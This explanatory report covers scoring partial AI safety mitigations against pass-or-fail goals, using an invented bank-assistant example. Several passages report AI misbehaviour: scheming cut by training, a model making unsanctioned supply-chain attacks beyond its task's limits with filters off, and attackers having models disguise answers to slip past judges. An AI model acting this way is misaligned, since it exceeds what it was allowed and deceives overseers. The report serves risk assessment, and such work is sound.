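# Scoring partial mitigations when safety goals are judged pass or fail

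## What a partial mitigation is, and why a pass-or-fail goal leaves it unscored

A partial mitigation is a safety measure that lowers the risk from a system without removing it. Nearly all safety measures for AI systems are partial. A filter against known ways of tricking a chatbot misses some new ones, and a human reviewer catches many but not all of a system's mistakes. According to *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions), the field moves so fast that no list of technical controls is likely to neutralise every threat. Developers therefore layer their controls, so that one still works when another fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that layering can protect much better than single measures, though all current techniques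 have flaws.

Safety goals are usually pass or fail. A regulator or a customer wants to know whether a system is safe enough, and an assessor has to answer yes or no. When the answer is still no, it is hard to decide how to score a measure that removed much of the risk.

### An invented example, and the terms

This case and its numbers are invented. A bank gives its customers an AI assistant that carries out account tasks, such as paying bills and answering questions about past transactions. Without controls, the bank expects 100 serious harmful events a year. Its goal is at most 20 a year overall, and at most 10 of any one of the three kinds in the table. The frauds arrive by three routes, which account for 20, 6 and 4 events. The bank has installed two controls: a confirmation step, in which the customer approves each payment before it goes out, and a filter on what reaches the assistant.

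| Kind of event | Expected per year without controls | Control in place |
|---|---|---|
| A: mistaken payments | 40 | Confirmation step, which cuts A by 90% |
| B: accidental disclosures of private data | 30 | None |
| C: frauds by people who manipulate the assistant | 30 | Filter, which closes the largest route |

A *safety goal* is a statement about a system that an assessor judges met or not met. The bank's two limits together make up one goal. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives a classic example from safety engineering, "no single failure shall cause loss of life". Goals for AI systems are often vaguer, such as "deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk", and an assessor cannot apply them until somebody decides what counts as unacceptable.

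A *sub-risk* is one of the separate ways to breach the goal, here A, B or C. The usual term in laws and standards is *hazard*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The bank counts only serious events and treats them as equally bad, so it can measure risk as the number of serious events per year, but few real systems allow this simplification.

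The list of sub-risks needs care because no later score can make up for a missing entry. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating deployed AI systems, distinguishes harm from technical failure, harm from misuse, and harm from behaviour the designers intended. A and B are failures and C is misuse. The bank has no entry for intended behaviour that hurts customers, and perhaps it should. Unlike failure, misuse involves people who respond to the system and its controls, so an estimate for C holds only for the version of the system and the amount of attacking effort that the testers tried.

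A *control* is any technical or organisational measure meant to reduce a risk. The filter and a rule that bank staff review large transfers are both controls. *Coverage* is the share of the total risk, or of its sub-risks, on which a control acts at all. The confirmation step acts only on A, so it covers 40 of the 100 expected events, or one of the three sub-risks.

*Effectiveness* is the fraction by which a control reduces a sub-risk that it covers. For example, the confirmation step's effectiveness on A is 90%. Each figure applies to one control and one sub-risk. The residual-risk formula in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) likewise has a separate estimate, between 0 and 1, for each control against each threat. A sandbox, which is a sealed-off environment for running code, lowers exposure to unexpected code execution, while limits on an agent's memory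 lower exposure to poisoned memories or leaked data. Similarly, in the extracts from its safety framework in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chip maker NVIDIA judges each control by its effect on the quantities behind the initial risk estimate. A guardrail on prompts, for instance, is credited for reducing how often hostile prompts get through to the model.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it in nearly the same words in its glossary entry *residual risk*. The risk before any controls is called inherent risk, which for the bank is the 100 events. Srivastava adds that only controls that have been tested and backed with evidence may lower the figure. The assessor then records an upper bound or openly abstains, and never silently treats a risk as zero. The 90% for the confirmation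 step is assumed for the example, and a real bank would have to demonstrate it.

The *verdict* is the assessor's final judgment on the goal, which can be pass, fail, or pass under stated conditions. An assessor might pass the assistant only for payments to people the customer has paid before. Srivastava's scheme has such an outcome, called Restrict, which allows a system to run within explicit limits on scope, exposure, duration and population. If evidence on a severe or irreversible harm is lacking, the conditions must also name a proven control that keeps that harm from reaching people. Limiting the system to 5% of customers would not be enough, because those customers would face the same danger as before.

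### Two ways of being partial

A control can fall short in coverage or in effectiveness. A gap in coverage leaves some sub-risks unchanged. B remains at 30 events however good the confirmation step is, because a customer who approves a payment does nothing to stop a leak. In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) trace each failure along a path through the parts of a system. They measure control as the ratio of the probability of catastrophe without the controls to the probability with them. A control on a part outside the path leaves that ratio at 1, whatever it achieves elsewhere.

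When a control falls short in effectiveness, it acts on the sub-risk but leaves some of it in place. Karim and colleagues model a warehouse robot that receives corrupted sensor readings. The probability of a catastrophe within three quarters of a second is 0.506 with controls on and, given the ratio of 1.527, about 0.77 without them, so the controls remove roughly a third of it. Feakins and colleagues describe the same situation in the language of safety engineering, where the first choice is to eliminate a hazard and the second is to reduce it. Their AI example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that a training technique cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. That is a reduction of more than 90%, at least as good as the bank's confirmation step, and the rest is residual risk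 that the developer must accept or work on further.

The distinction matters because A and B need different remedies. Improving the confirmation step could reduce A further, but it won't reduce B, which needs its own control. Averages hide this difference. If a system's sub-risks are equally large, a control that eliminates half of them lowers the total as much as one that halves them all, but only the first leaves some sub-risks unreduced. A limit on each sub-risk, like the bank's limit of 10, can distinguish between the two controls, which a limit on the total can't do.

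How finely an assessor divides a risk can change the way in which a control counts as partial. The bank's filter closes one of three routes for fraud. If C is a single sub-risk, the filter reduces it without removing it, but if each route is a separate sub-risk, the filter eliminates one and leaves two untouched. Both descriptions are correct, but they suggest different summaries of what the filter achieves, so the assessor has to fix the list of sub-risks before scoring any control. Here, C is one sub-risk with three routes. The same issue arises with guardrails against prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text an AI system reads). *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* warns that a guardrail trained on past attacks may not generalise to novel ones. If it doesn't, a single success rate combines strong protection against old attacks with little or none against new ones.

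Both kinds of shortfall appear in a scoring rule for ordinary computer security. eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* covers a US scheme for checking how defence contractors protect sensitive government information, and it allows part credit on just two requirements at the scheme's middle level. The first is multi-factor authentication, a login that requires a second proof of identity. A contractor may have it for remote and privileged users but not for everyone else, which is a gap in coverage. The second is encryption. A contractor may encrypt its data with a product that lacks the required federal validation, which leaves doubt about how well the encryption works. In either case the contractor loses three points, instead of the five it would lose with nothing in place.

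### Who does the scoring

An auditor compares evidence about a system with a goal or a standard. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) lists examining documents and mechanisms, interviewing people, and testing as the three methods for security assessments. Its procedures allow the system's own developers or the organisation's security staff to do the assessment. Even an external assessor may not be independent. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results. Such an assessor is under some pressure to be generous about how much a control achieves.

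A red team is a group of testers who attack a system to find its failures. At the bank, they would naturally test C. One successful attack proves that a control is partial, but a week without one proves little, because the outcome depends heavily on the testers' skill. Ziosi and colleagues note that red-teaming regularly misses failures before deployment, and they point to a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies.

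A conformity assessment body checks whether a product meets the requirements of a law, such as the EU AI Act. Compliance may not reflect how much risk is left. An auditor may draw on a red team's findings, and a conformity body may draw on the work of both, so a vague statement about a control in the red team's report can become a firm one in the conformity assessment.

### What pass or fail leaves out, and what a percentage adds

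Sub-risk B alone is enough to make the bank's assistant fail its goal. B has no control, and its 30 events exceed both the limit of 10 for a single sub-risk and the limit of 20 for all sub-risks combined. The assistant would also have failed without the two controls, so its binary score is "fail" both before and after the bank installed them.

That entry correctly answers whether the assistant met the goal, but it is useless for most other purposes. A manager who sees it cannot tell this assistant from one with no protection, or learn that the next control should go to B. If only the score counts, the bank also has little reason to pay for any control that does not change the result to a pass.

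The US defence scheme has this problem on a larger scale. A requirement is "Not Met" if any of its objectives is unsatisfied. DoD CIO's *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards* sets out a maximum score of 110 points for the middle level, equal to the number of requirements. On all but two of those requirements, a contractor that has satisfied every objective except one loses as many points as a contractor that has not started. An incomplete requirement can also get full credit, because a temporary deficiency that the contractor is correcting under a proper operational plan counts as "Met".

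A negative finding may not mean that a control is weak. Ross and Pillitteri's procedures allow two findings, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied", and assessors also use the second when they could not get enough information to decide. Srivastava separates these cases by marking a claim as refuted when evidence shows a violation and as unresolved when the evidence is inadequate. Unresolved does not mean safe, but the next step is a test rather than the repair that a refuted claim requires.

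Reporting a percentage instead can make the assistant look safer than it is, because the percentage measures how much the bank has done, while the goal concerns how much risk is left. The bank could truthfully report that its confirmation step is 90% effective, that two of its three sub-risks now have a control, and that those two accounted for 70% of the expected harm. A reader would think the assistant was nearly safe, although B alone breaks both limits.

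Grades for effort have the same weakness. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) contains a rubric with an intermediate grade for teams that have partly considered their risks and mitigations but still have significant gaps. A team with this grade has at least tried to mitigate one likely and serious harm, which is useful to know, but almost any amount of risk could remain.

Many AI safety tests score each case as pass or fail, then report the proportion that pass. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 79% of the benchmarks in its survey rely mainly or entirely on this pass rate. The rate typically comes without a confidence interval. Two systems with the same pass rate can pose quite different risks in use, because the rate gives a leaked address and an emptied account the same weight.

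There is still a case for judging safety goals pass or fail. Ziosi and colleagues observe that numerical risk scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, and that evidence on how well controls for the most advanced AI systems work is severely limited. Many of those controls are recent, and some have no sustained record in real use, so an assessor who credits them with exact percentages may be inventing the numbers. A strict "fail" also stops a developer from offsetting a serious danger with improvements elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. The bank has decided that it should for its own assistant, and has set a limit on each sub-risk, so even a perfect confirmation step could not make up for the leaks.

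## Setting the pass mark before scoring any control

The bank could fail its assistant without argument because it had written down its limits beforehand. Such a limit is a *pass mark*, the highest level of residual risk at which a goal still counts as met. Laws and standards usually call it an *acceptance criterion*.

### Why the limit comes first

Suppose the bank had measured the controls without first setting limits. If both controls work as described, the confirmation step leaves 4 mistaken payments a year and the filter leaves 10 frauds. Adding the 30 leaks gives 44 events a year instead of 100. The project team could then argue that a cut of more than half is plainly good enough, and propose a limit of 45, chosen to fit the assistant's own result. Nobody could refute them from the measurements, because measuring how much harm occurs doesn't determine how much the bank should accept.

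Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that a limit fixed in advance can prevent this. The UK Ministry of Defence raises the same worry in *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* (2021), a procedure for judging the safety of military equipment. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", a British test of whether a risk is low enough.) The ministry warns project teams that they will be tempted to deal with a failure by changing the criteria, and tells them to resist, particularly when they have a feasible way to reduce the risk. If the criteria go out of date, for example after a change of policy, the project's safety committee has to agree how to reconcile the old ones with the new.

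If a limit is only a number, a team that wanted to pass could exclude frauds in which the customer was careless, or count only the events that customers report within a month. Koessler and colleagues therefore want a limit to specify the types of harm in scope, the period, the territory and what counts as causing the harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" in one company's policy. Such words leave all of these points undecided until the results are in.

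Fixing the limit also gives a team more reason to produce a low risk estimate, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies bring in outside assessors and have each estimate only one step of a risk, which would make it hard for any one assessor to skew the total estimate.

### A limit on each sub-risk, on the total, or on both

A limit on each sub-risk protects the people who bear that harm, while a limit on the total lets the developer reduce risk wherever that is cheapest. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle of the second kind, "globally at least equivalent", which lets an organisation accept one risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere.

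To compare the two rules, the bank can consider the two options below for dealing with the leaks. Both keep the confirmation step and the filter in place.

| | A: payments | B: leaks | C: frauds | Total | Each at most 10? | Total at most 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 | 30 | 10 | 44 | Fail | Fail |
| Option 1: a new control removes two thirds of the leaks | 4 | 10 | 10 | 24 | Pass | Fail |
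| Option 2: a new control removes 60% of the leaks, and the filter also closes the second fraud route | 4 | 12 | 4 | 20 | Fail | Pass |

The leak control in option 1 would turn a fail into a pass if the bank had only the limits on each sub-risk, but it would not change the verdict if the bank had only the limit on the total. Option 2 leaves fewer harmful events than option 1 but fails on the leaks. Because the bank has both limits, neither option is enough. Combining the better leak control with the extended filter would leave 18 events, and the bank would pass.

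The total limit adds a constraint only if it is lower than the sum of the smaller limits. The bank's three limits of 10 together allow 30 events, so its total limit of 20 adds a constraint. A total limit of 30 would add nothing, because any system that met the three smaller limits would also meet it.

The list of sub-risks matters here too. If the bank treated each fraud route as a sub-risk with its own limit of 10, the routes with 6 and 4 events would pass without any control, and the bank could accept 20 frauds a year instead of 10. Koessler and colleagues say that the narrower the type of risk, the stricter its limit should be. They cite American rocket launches, which used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The industry then switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. This hardly changed the total risk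 allowed, but it changed how partial controls were treated. A launch with a risk of 80 in a million from debris and 5 in a million from each of the others would have failed under the old rule but would pass under the new one.

The UK Ministry of Defence uses both kinds of limit. Its criteria must allow a project to judge the risk from each accident and the overall risk from the system, and the project must demonstrate that it meets the criteria for both. The ministry's *SMP09. Risk Acceptance* (2022) also requires, for the final decision, that the project has done all that is reasonably practicable about the risks "individually and in total". The EU AI Act has a similar double test for high-risk systems. The ministry also allows different criteria for different groups of people, with the strictest for the general public. The bank could likewise set a lower fraud limit for customers who are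 least able to spot a fraud, since 10 frauds a year would look worse if they all fell on the same few people.

A limit on each sub-risk prevents a low risk in one area from offsetting a high risk in another, but many tolerable harms can still add up to an intolerable total. An assessor should therefore have a reason for leaving out either the sub-risk limits or a limit on the total.

### As low as reasonably practicable

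A single limit gives a developer no reason to reduce risk further after meeting it. British safety law requires employers to keep reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains the test in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which weighed a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may refuse a safety measure only if this sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a measure can be compulsory even when the sacrifice outweighs the benefit. In HSE's example, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

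HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets limits on the duty by dividing risks into three bands. In the top band, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, apart from exceptional cases. In the bottom band, it is broadly acceptable, and inspectors would not usually demand more. In the middle band, it is tolerable, and people may run it for its benefits provided that it is ALARP. For an individual's risk of death, HSE puts the upper boundary at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, and the lower boundary at 1 in a million a year for both. These figures are guidelines, not rigid benchmarks. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidance for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles behind the bands.

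The Ministry of Defence uses the bands to decide which risks to accept. A tolerable risk is acceptable only if the project has shown that it is ALARP. A broadly acceptable risk needs no such proof, though the project should still reduce it where reasonable. An unacceptable risk normally stays unacceptable even when the project has done everything practicable to reduce it.

Under this rule a partial control can be compulsory and still not be enough. Suppose the bank treats more than 10 leaks a year as unacceptable and fewer than 1 as broadly acceptable, and values the prevention of one leak at £5,000. It considers three controls in turn:

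- Masking account numbers would cut the leaks from 30 to 15. It costs £40,000 a year and prevents £75,000 of harm, so the bank must install it. The assistant still fails, because 15 leaks is in the unacceptable band.
- Keeping each customer's data in a separate store would cut the leaks from 15 to 5. It costs £600,000 and prevents £50,000 of harm, a ratio of 12 to 1. In the tolerable band the bank could probably refuse it. Here the cost is no excuse, and if nothing cheaper works, the bank must either pay or stop the assistant from handling private data.
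- A human check on every reply would prevent 2 of the remaining 5 leaks. It costs £200,000 and prevents £10,000 of harm. The risk is now tolerable and the ratio is 20 to 1, so the bank can decline and still pass on this sub-risk.

HSE has no formula for deciding when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, HSE mentions rules of thumb from its nuclear division: costs of up to 3 times the benefits for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to the public and 10 times for high ones. The larger the risk, the more an employer must be willing to spend on each unit of reduction. A tight budget is no defence, according to both of the ministry's procedures. HSE accepts that bringing older equipment up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, but says that "partial upgrades" may still be necessary.

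Under ALARP, an assessor needs a record of the controls that the developer rejected as well as those it installed, because a pass in the tolerable band depends on both. The ministry expects evidence that the project team actively looked for further reductions. A team that has not looked can rely only on having followed good practice, which the ministry considers a weak justification in many cases. For AI systems it will often be weaker still, because there is little established practice to follow. Where a new technology has none, HSE goes back to first principles and compares the risk with the sacrifice directly. For the bank, that comparison depends on the £5,000 figure, which a customer whose data has leaked might well dispute. Koessler and colleagues note that critics of ALARP find it vague and blame it for excessive caution and for stifling innovation. It is vague, but the top band limits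 the effect of this, since 15 leaks would fail however much it cost to reduce them.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly use *capability thresholds* and rarely state a limit on risk. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs extra safety measures, such as the ability to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Testers can measure ability much more easily than risk, but the same ability can carry more or less risk depending on how many people would misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well society can defend itself.

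A capability threshold is also poorly suited to scoring partial controls. Suppose a monitor blocks 60% of dangerous requests. The underlying model is as capable as before, so its capability score does not change, and the developer needs another standard for deciding whether 60% is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that capability tests can't establish whether safety measures are in proportion to the threat.

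A *risk threshold* directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest capping the number of percentage points by which a model may raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage. Aviation has used such limits for decades. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

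A pass mark needs both a severity and a probability. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk through events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, as Jackson and colleagues report. It sets no numerical probability. Under HSE's criterion for major industrial sites, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A control that halved the frequency from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 6,000 a year would bring a chemical plant within that limit. With only a severity threshold, an assessor could not say what the same control had achieved.

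Koessler and colleagues propose a way to connect the two types of threshold. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then map the paths from a model's abilities to harm, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would become too high without further safety measures. Jackson and colleagues compare two newer methods for estimating risk. In one, experts estimate the probability of each step in an attack, and a simulation combines their answers into a range for the yearly damage. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes whose probabilities depend on one another, to calculate the chance of crossing a limit. The network includes defences, so adding a partial control changes the calculated chance.

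The main objection is that the estimates are too uncertain to support a limit. Analysts have few past incidents to learn from, so they depend on models and expert judgment, which are less reliable. Companies know what their models can do, but governments know more about the attackers. Jackson and colleagues found in 2026 that the field still had no agreed method, and that most models treated their inputs as independent, usually without justification.

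Koessler and colleagues accept much of this. They reply that, until the estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. Crossing a threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. They also observe that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they write it down.

The reply justifies setting risk thresholds, but a threshold that only informs a decision can't by itself give an auditor a pass. This matters more the closer the estimate is to the limit. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten can't show whether a system near the limit passes, but it can show that a system estimated at a hundred times the limit fails. Copying a limit from another industry won't help much either, because the limits Koessler and colleagues cite for accidents that kill 1,000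 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

### Comparison with products already on the market

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by asking whether its product is more dangerous than what people already use. European transport regulation has a similar principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *Marginal risk* is the difference in risk between the product and a chosen baseline. The baseline might be a world without the product, the company's previous model or a competitor's model, and whether the product passes can depend on which one is chosen.

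Competitors are a particularly doubtful baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025 and found that at least six referred to marginal risk relative to competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI said they might lower their own safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without equivalent ones. They reasoned that strict safeguards on one model do little good when a similar model lacks them. OpenAI said it would do so only if the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully increase, and that it would announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

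The reasoning holds for some risks but not others. A criminal who can already use an unprotected model may gain little from a second one. But Williams and colleagues point out that he may not know about the first model, find it hard to use, or achieve more by combining the two. Harm from accidents, such as bad medical advice, grows with the number of people who use a poorly protected model, so each company that lowers its safeguards adds to it. Companies may also misjudge the comparison because they can't see all of a competitor's safeguards.

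Small increases in risk can accumulate even when each comparison is accurate. Suppose the bank's assistant caused 20 harmful events a year, and the bank approved each new version if it added no more than 5% to the risk of the previous one. After ten versions, the total could reach about 33 a year, although every version had passed. The same can happen across an industry when each company treats its own increase as negligible. Comparing every version with a baseline fixed at one date would prevent this, because a second 5% increase would exceed the allowance. An absolute limit alongside the comparison would also prevent it.

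### Choosing a safety margin

The bank's expected number of frauds is 10, which is exactly the limit. A pass would be safe only if the filter performed as estimated all year. A *safety margin* is the gap an assessor leaves between the estimated risk and the pass mark to allow for error and change. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it must allow for changes in the source of the risk (such as new capabilities), weaknesses in the assessment, and controls that people bypass or switch off. They find that companies often leave the margin out.

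An assessor can build the margin from these causes instead of picking a round number. Suppose the bank thinks the true risk could be 25% higher than its estimate, and expects use of the assistant to grow by 20% before the next review. Together these could multiply the risk by 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5. To stay within its limits, the bank should aim for an estimated total of no more than 20 ÷ 1.5, or about 13, and no more than about 6.7 for each sub-risk. The mistaken payments, at 4, still pass, but the frauds do not. The combined plan, which left 18 events in total, no longer passes either.

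For fraud, a general percentage isn't enough, because attackers adapt. If they reopened a quarter of the route that the filter closes, 5 frauds a year would return. The bank should estimate these frauds separately and add them before applying the factor of 1.5. If the testers have already reported a cautious upper bound, the 25% for error in the estimate may be unnecessary, because it would count the same doubt twice.

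A wider margin means rejecting more safe systems but approving fewer unsafe ones. How wide it should be depends on which mistake is worse. HSE requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially when the harm would be irreversible. The bank can refund a mistaken payment but can't take back leaked data, so leaks should have a wider margin than payments.

The bank should fix the margin at the same time as the pass mark, or the team could shrink it to fit the results. The bank can then test its assumptions by varying them, as HSE recommends for cost-benefit analysis. If growth of 30% instead of 20% would turn a pass into a fail, the bank needs a better forecast or an earlier review.

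## Measuring how far a control reduces one sub-risk

So far the bank has only assumed that its confirmation step removes 90% of mistaken payments and that its filter closes one route for fraud. To claim credit for either control, it has to test the assistant without the control, test it again with the control, compare the results and state how uncertain the comparison is. The result is the control's effectiveness:

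effectiveness = 1 − (rate of harm with the control ÷ rate of harm without it)

To measure the confirmation step's effectiveness, testers could write 200 payment requests that they know the assistant will misread. All 200 mistaken payments would go out without the step. If customers in the trial stop 180 and approve 20, the effectiveness is 1 − 20/200, or 90%. At that rate, 4 of the 40 mistaken payments that the bank expects each year would still go out.

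A trial in which customers stopped 18 of 20 requests would also give 90%, but the evidence would be much weaker. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) for the share of mistakes that customers miss would run from about 1% to 32%. That is 0.5 to 13 mistaken payments a year, a range that includes the bank's limit of 10. With 200 requests, the interval is 6% to 15%, or 2.5 to 6 payments a year, which is clearly within the limit. Even so, the bank is assuming that customers pay as much attention in daily life as in the trial, and someone who approves payments every day may stop reading the screen.

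### Why both tests are necessary

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reviewed what the leading AI companies had published and found that few had tested their models both with and without safeguards. They argue that a test without safeguards estimates the harm people could do if they got round the safeguards or stole the model, while a test with safeguards estimates the harm they could do through the product as sold. The second estimate is only a lower bound, because no tester can try every attack.

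The two results can combine in four ways. If a model lacks the dangerous ability and refuses dangerous requests, the risk is small. If it lacks the ability but doesn't refuse, it may be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before building a more capable model. A model that has the ability and refuses reliably may be safe behind a company's own interface, as long as nobody can steal or retrain it. A model that has the ability and complies needs stronger safeguards before any release.

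Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that safeguards rarely block. They rewrote the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%. A test of knowledge alone would not have shown this difference. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored 45% on knowledge, so a failure of its safeguards would have mattered less. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter statement of the argument, the team stresses that this was a demonstration and that its cut-off points were arbitrary.

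The team couldn't calculate an effectiveness figure from the demonstration, because one test measured knowledge and the other measured willingness. To calculate one, they would have had to put the same 39 requests to a version of each model that never refuses.

Bowen and colleagues argue that developers need to know both whether a model can do the dangerous thing and whether its safeguards reliably stop it. To the objection that one good result is enough to show that a model is safe, they reply that developers need the other to plan for the worst case and for more capable models. The case for having both results is even stronger when scoring controls. A model that lacks a dangerous ability may well meet its safety goal, but its safeguards deserve no credit for that, because there was no risk to reduce.

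In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on agents, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence in place. The same attack's success rate would be close to zero with any defence added to that model, even one that did nothing.

### What a test with safeguards off can show

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the first half of such a comparison on 1 December 2026. It asked three OpenAI models to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

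In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI warns that its results do not reflect performance in public deployment because it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The released GPT-6.2 Astra might succeed almost as often as it did in the test, or almost never, depending on how well its safeguards work. The test provides no evidence about that, so an assessor can't use it to credit or dismiss the safeguards.

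The test shows how much capability the safeguards have to hold back. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who removed the safeguards would have that ability at about that cost. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are more informative about the released product, because safeguards are unlikely to make a model better at hacking. But those failures show only that the model failed under the conditions of the test.

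Those conditions also limit what we can conclude from the successes. The network had automatic protection software but nobody responding to the attack, and AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. All of this made the network easier to attack than it would normally be. However, Zorz reports that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results. Chance also matters, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 attempts about one time in 20.

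To complete the comparison, a tester would have to run the same models on the same network, with the same budget but with the safeguards on, and try to bypass them.

AISI sometimes has a good reason to omit the second test. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), it studied whether the model would attack targets outside the limits of its task. AISI turned off the filters that block such behaviour to see what the model would attempt without them. GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than two earlier models. This result describes the model's tendencies and gives a useful baseline for later tests of the filters.

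### Making the comparison fair

The control should be the only difference between the two tests. *HarnessSafe* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, recorded 72 successes in the 279 cases used for its comparisons, or 25.8%. The rate on its full set of 328 cases was 24.7%, but its rules forbid using that rate as the baseline because the controlled runs covered only the 279 cases. The two rates are close here, but they could have been far apart if the other 49 cases had been unusually easy or hard. *HarnessSafe* also discards any run in which the testers can't confirm that the change they were testing took effect, since a run with a filter mistakenly left off, for example, is no evidence about the filter.

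Reports also differ in how they express a reduction. *COHORT* (2026) replays an attack on a computer network before and after a change, then subtracts the new success rate from the old one. A control that cuts the success rate from 10% to 1% therefore scores 9 percentage points, while one that cuts it from 90% to 45% scores 45, although the first reduces the rate by nine-tenths and the second by half. If a report gives both rates, readers can calculate either the absolute or the relative reduction. *COHORT* also allows a negative score for a change that makes attacks succeed more often, which a developer could not detect without testing the network before the change.

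Somebody, or more often another AI model, also has to judge whether each attack succeeded. This judge makes mistakes, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express as a formula:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes × (1 − true rate))

They give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. If these were one system before and after adding a control, an assessor would credit the control with removing almost a quarter of the risk when it had removed none.

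Once a filter is in place, attackers may persuade the model to disguise its answers, and a judge that can't read the disguised answers will count those attacks as failures. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) guarded against this in *Constitutional Classifiers* by having a model translate disguised answers into plain English before grading them. An assessor can also have people check a sample of the judge's decisions from each test separately.

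### What a run without successes proves

Suppose the bank's testers make 300 independent fraud attempts using the method the filter is meant to block. Without the filter, 60 attempts (20%) succeed, and with it, none do. The filter's observed effectiveness is 100%, but the true success rate with the filter may not be zero.

If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^300. At *p* = 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A rate of 1% or more would therefore produce this result less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound is just under 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of the bound. To lower it to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

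If the rate were 1%, compared with the 20% baseline, the control would be 95% effective. The route accounted for 20 frauds a year, so 1 could remain. With the 10 frauds from the other two routes, the total could be 11, just over the limit. The baseline is uncertain too, and a careful assessor would include that in the calculation.

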